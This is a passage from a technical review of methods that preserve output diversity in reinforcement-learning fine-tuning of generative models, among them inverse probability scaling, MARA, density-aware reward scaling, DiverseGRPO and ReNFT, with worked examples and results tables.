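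### Dividing the score by an output's probability

Common outputs get larger total updates in ordinary reinforcement learning because the generator samples them more often. Sinha and colleagues cancel this advantage by dividing each output's score by its current probability. For a generator that stores one number z_i per output, the update becomes

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=D_i-p_i\sum_j D_j$$

This is zero for every output exactly when p_i = D_i/Z. When the three voices start at 20%, 30% and 50%, their updates are 0.46, 0.17 and −0.63. The warm and husky voices' shares rise and the tinny voice's share falls until the three reach 39%, 37% and 24%.

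The average of D/p always equals the sum of all the scores, so the generator cannot increase it. Inverse probability scaling works only because training treats the p in the denominator as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. The resulting update minimises forward KL to D/Z, so the method is a form of distribution matching.

The value of p for each outcome is rarely available for a real generator, so Sinha and colleagues estimate it from the group of answers that GRPO draws for a prompt. If a group has eight correct answers, six of them A and two B, each A gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4. Both answers then have the same total weight, and B becomes more likely. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from this group because every answer has the same score.

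They first tested the method on a grid with a high-scoring region near each corner. In two dimensions, it reduced the average error in the learned distribution by 89%, from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the error fell by only 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. One likely reason is that a larger grid has many more cells, so a group seldom contains the same cell twice. If all the answers in a group differ, they have the same estimated frequency, and the method reduces to ordinary GRPO.

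The gains were much larger on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems with many valid answers. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that each trained model produced. FlowRL is another method for matching a distribution of scores.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D shapes | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

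Group size and the cap on very large weights both affect the result. On causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across the settings tried, and it did not improve steadily as groups grew.

The results on molecules are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues allowed 5,000 evaluations on a drug-design task called ALL-AMIDE. Inverse probability scaling found 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.80, while REINVENT, an established method, found one. But in another paper's test on a task of the same name, REINVENT found its first 100 such molecules within about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must differ in some way, and the REINVENT baseline used by Sinha and colleagues may have been unusually weak.

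### Equal probability above a threshold

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. It keeps the usual KL penalty but changes the scores, so that the penalised target gives equal probability to every output above a threshold τ. In each batch, the method picks an anchor z, which is the good output that the starting model was most likely to produce. Outputs below τ keep their scores, and each output x above it gets

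$$D(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(z)}{\pi_{ref}(x)}$$

The second term exactly offsets the starting model's preference for the anchor. With τ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the husky voice is the anchor because it starts at 30%. It keeps its score of 0.90, and the warm voice gets 0.90 + 0.1 × log(0.3/0.2), or 0.94. This makes the target 48% warm, 48% husky and 4% tinny. At β = 0.01, the target is half warm and half husky, whereas the ordinary penalised target is 99% warm.

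MARA aims for equal probability per output, not per mode, so it does not need to tell modes apart. This is convenient, but it gives more probability to modes that contain more outputs. If a model can word one good joke in 1,000 ways and another in 10, the first joke gets 99% of the target probability. MARA also needs the starting model's probability for each output, which language models provide directly but GANs do not.

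When a language model had to answer 1 or 2 at random, ordinary training nearly always collapsed onto one answer. With MARA, many runs learned to give both about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user requests:

| Training | Training score | Score from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
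| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar method) | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

MARA lost little of the training score and did better on a reward model not used in training. The evidence on variety is weaker. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out, and a measure based on meaning showed no improvement over GRPO.

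On two drug-design tasks, MARA increased the number of high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, but it did not find more kinds of molecule. On one task, the number of clearly dissimilar groups fell from 67 to 59. This is consistent with a target that spreads probability over individual outputs.

### Estimating how crowded an output's surroundings are

Two generated images are almost never identical, so counting repeats doesn't work for them. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, count near neighbours instead. A separate network turns each of the G outputs in a group into a list of features y_i, and the method divides each score by

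$$\rho_i=\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

An output far from all others has ρ = 1, because the count includes the output itself. If three images are nearly identical and a fourth is different, the first three have ρ close to 3. If the first three each score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.6, the adjusted scores are about 0.3 for each of the three and 0.6 for the fourth.

The width h determines what counts as near. If it is very small, every output looks isolated and the scores don't change. If it is very large, ρ is the same for every output and has no effect on GRPO. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

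Shekhawat and colleagues first tested the method on a flat square where the score has four equal peaks:

| Method | Average score | Share of outputs at each peak |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.96 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% |
| GFlowNet | 3.44 | 32%, 19%, 29%, 21% |
| GRPO with density scaling | 4.59 | 25%, 25%, 26%, 24% |

The average score is lower mostly because of the target. If the score is the density of the four-peaked distribution, a perfect match would average about 3.5, because it would include outputs on the slopes as well as at the summits. Density scaling averaged 4.59. It balanced the peaks almost perfectly but still bunched outputs too closely around each one. The GFlowNet balanced the peaks less well but reproduced their shapes better.

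They then trained a small language model to rewrite prompts for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. One score was 1 for any image with a CLIP similarity above 0.2 and 0 for the rest. CLIP similarity is a learned measure of how well an image fits a text. A combined score also rewarded attractive images and closer matches.

| Method | Effective number of images (Vendi Score) | CLIP similarity |
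|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| CADS, no training | 12.93 | 0.26 |
| GRPO, pass-or-fail score | 9.47 | 0.26 |
| Density scaling, pass-or-fail score | 20.13 | 0.22 |
| GRPO, combined score | 8.76 | 0.24 |
| Density scaling, combined score | 13.04 | 0.24 |

With the pass-or-fail score, variety more than doubled, but the images drifted towards the lowest similarity that still earned full marks. On a second set of prompts, the average similarity fell to 0.21. Some of the extra variety therefore probably comes from images that fit the prompt less well. The combined score avoided this but increased variety less. CADS, which only changes how the finished generator uses its prompt, achieved almost the same variety and matched the prompts better, without reinforcement learning.

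### Scoring a set of images

*DiverseGRPO*, by Liu and colleagues, adds a bonus that depends on the whole set of images for a caption. A network trained to judge visual similarity as people do measures the distance between each pair, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images into groups. An image in a group of n out of N images gets its ordinary score plus

$$0.7\sqrt{N/n}$$

If 12 images fall into groups of nine, two and one, the bonuses are 0.81, 1.71 and 2.42. The average bonus is highest when the groups are equally large, so repetition now lowers the objective. Suppose images in one group score 0.95 and those in another score 0.90. The generator would eventually produce only the first group without the bonus, but with it the average total is highest at a split of about 55% to 45%, assuming the clustering always groups the images correctly.

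Liu and colleagues also changed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the variety in the final images, because those steps fix the layout. The usual KL penalty divides by the amount of noise, so it is weakest in those steps. Their version removes that division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, so that training can still improve detail in the later ones.

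Across three combinations of generator and score, the two changes together raised the average distance between images by 14% to 19%, while quality scores stayed level or rose slightly. The baseline had no KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the improvement in quality too much. These results therefore don't show how the method compares with a well-tuned penalty.

### Restoring variety after collapse

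Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, start from an image model that has already collapsed. They argue that training on a score makes some modes very rare but doesn't erase the model's ability to produce them. Their repair has three stages:

1. The model draws 24 images with an empty prompt, which reveals what it tends to draw unasked. A separate network then picks the training prompts least like those images.
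2. For each chosen prompt, the model draws two images from the same noise. In one, the original generator carries out every third denoising step. In the other, the tuned model carries out every third step without the prompt.
3. The learned score ranks the two images, and training moves the model towards the better one and away from the worse. When the score is continuous, a safeguard ensures that at least half the preferred images come from the route that uses the original generator.

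Bao and colleagues applied 50 steps of repair to versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that they had tuned on PickScore, which predicts people's preferences, and GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects.

| Model | PickScore | Diversity after PickScore training | GenEval | Diversity after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| Tuned on the score | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
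| DiverseGRPO | 22.99 | 0.163 | 0.869 | 0.198 |
| Repaired | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

They report that the repaired models keep about 99% of the tuned models' scores. That sounds better than it is for PickScore, because the original model already scored 21.73. Measured by the improvement from tuning, the repair kept 86% on PickScore and 97% on GenEval. It recovered 57% and 43% of the lost diversity. (The original model used a different sampling setting, so these last two figures are approximate.)

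The recovery is good evidence that the missing variety was still accessible. But the method uses the original generator to restore that variety, so the recovery doesn't show that the tuned parameters alone retained all of it. Developers also have to keep the original model, and the method can't add modes that the original model never had.

### Errors in the score and in the measure of variety

MARA is particularly vulnerable to errors in the score because it removes the starting model's preferences among outputs above the threshold. The garbled sound, for example, starts with a probability of one in a billion and gets a perfect learned score by mistake. At β = 0.01, it would appear less than once in a million samples from the ordinary penalised target. MARA's target makes it as common as the warm and husky voices, at a third each. In practice, training would hardly ever sample such a rare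 sound and so could not promote it. A faulty output that appears once in a thousand attempts is a more realistic danger.

A generator can also exploit the variety term. Under density scaling, four similar images that each score 0.9 end up with about 0.23 each, while an unusual image that scores 0.3 keeps its full score. DiverseGRPO's bonus can outweigh quality more clearly because it is added to the score. In the 12-image example, an image that scores 0 but forms its own group gets a total of 2.42, while a good image from the largest group gets 1.71. Quality held up in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so this did not happen on a large scale there.

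Variety terms also reward whatever differences their measure detects. A clustering algorithm with a fixed number of groups will divide even 12 nearly identical portraits, perhaps by background colour, and the variety term will then reward the rarest background. Similarly, much of the added variety in d'Aliberti and colleagues' language models came from swapping paired divisors. To detect this, developers need to check variety with a different measure from the one used in training, and preferably with human judges.

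### Comparison with stopping early

To justify its extra complexity, a method should preserve more variety than an earlier checkpoint from ordinary training that matches it in quality. Most of the main experiments compare finished models instead.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Comparison with earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo with People | People whose choices follow the scores | Many human choices | Not applicable, as it trains no generator |
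| GFlowNet | Positive scores and objects built in steps | High-scoring objects can stay too rare | None |
| Inverse probability scaling | Outcomes that repeat and can be matched | Sensitive to group size | None |
| MARA | A threshold and the starting model's probabilities | Little extra computation | On the 1-or-2 task |
| Density scaling | Features that reflect real differences | Lower average score | None |
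| DiverseGRPO | A similarity measure and clustering | Comparing every pair of images | Quality and variety tracked during training |
| ReNFT | The original generator | 50 further training steps | None at equal quality |

In the most direct test, GX-Chen and colleagues plotted correctness against variety for checkpoints throughout training on the 1-or-2 task. MARA's checkpoints matched the best correctness of ordinary training and had more variety. Stopping ordinary training early could not have done as well on this task, but the task has only two right answers.

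Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for images. Quality rose about as fast with DiverseGRPO as without it, and variety fell more slowly, so stopping the baseline at a given quality would have left less variety than DiverseGRPO had at that quality. The ReNFT results lack a comparison with an earlier checkpoint whose PickScore was also 23.26. That checkpoint would have needed no repair and might have been nearly as varied.

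These methods still require choosing a checkpoint. Variety declined during training even with DiverseGRPO. In the PickScore repair, it peaked after about 35 steps and then fell, because images from the route without the prompt began to win more of the comparisons. Bao and colleagues therefore ended the repair at 50 steps.
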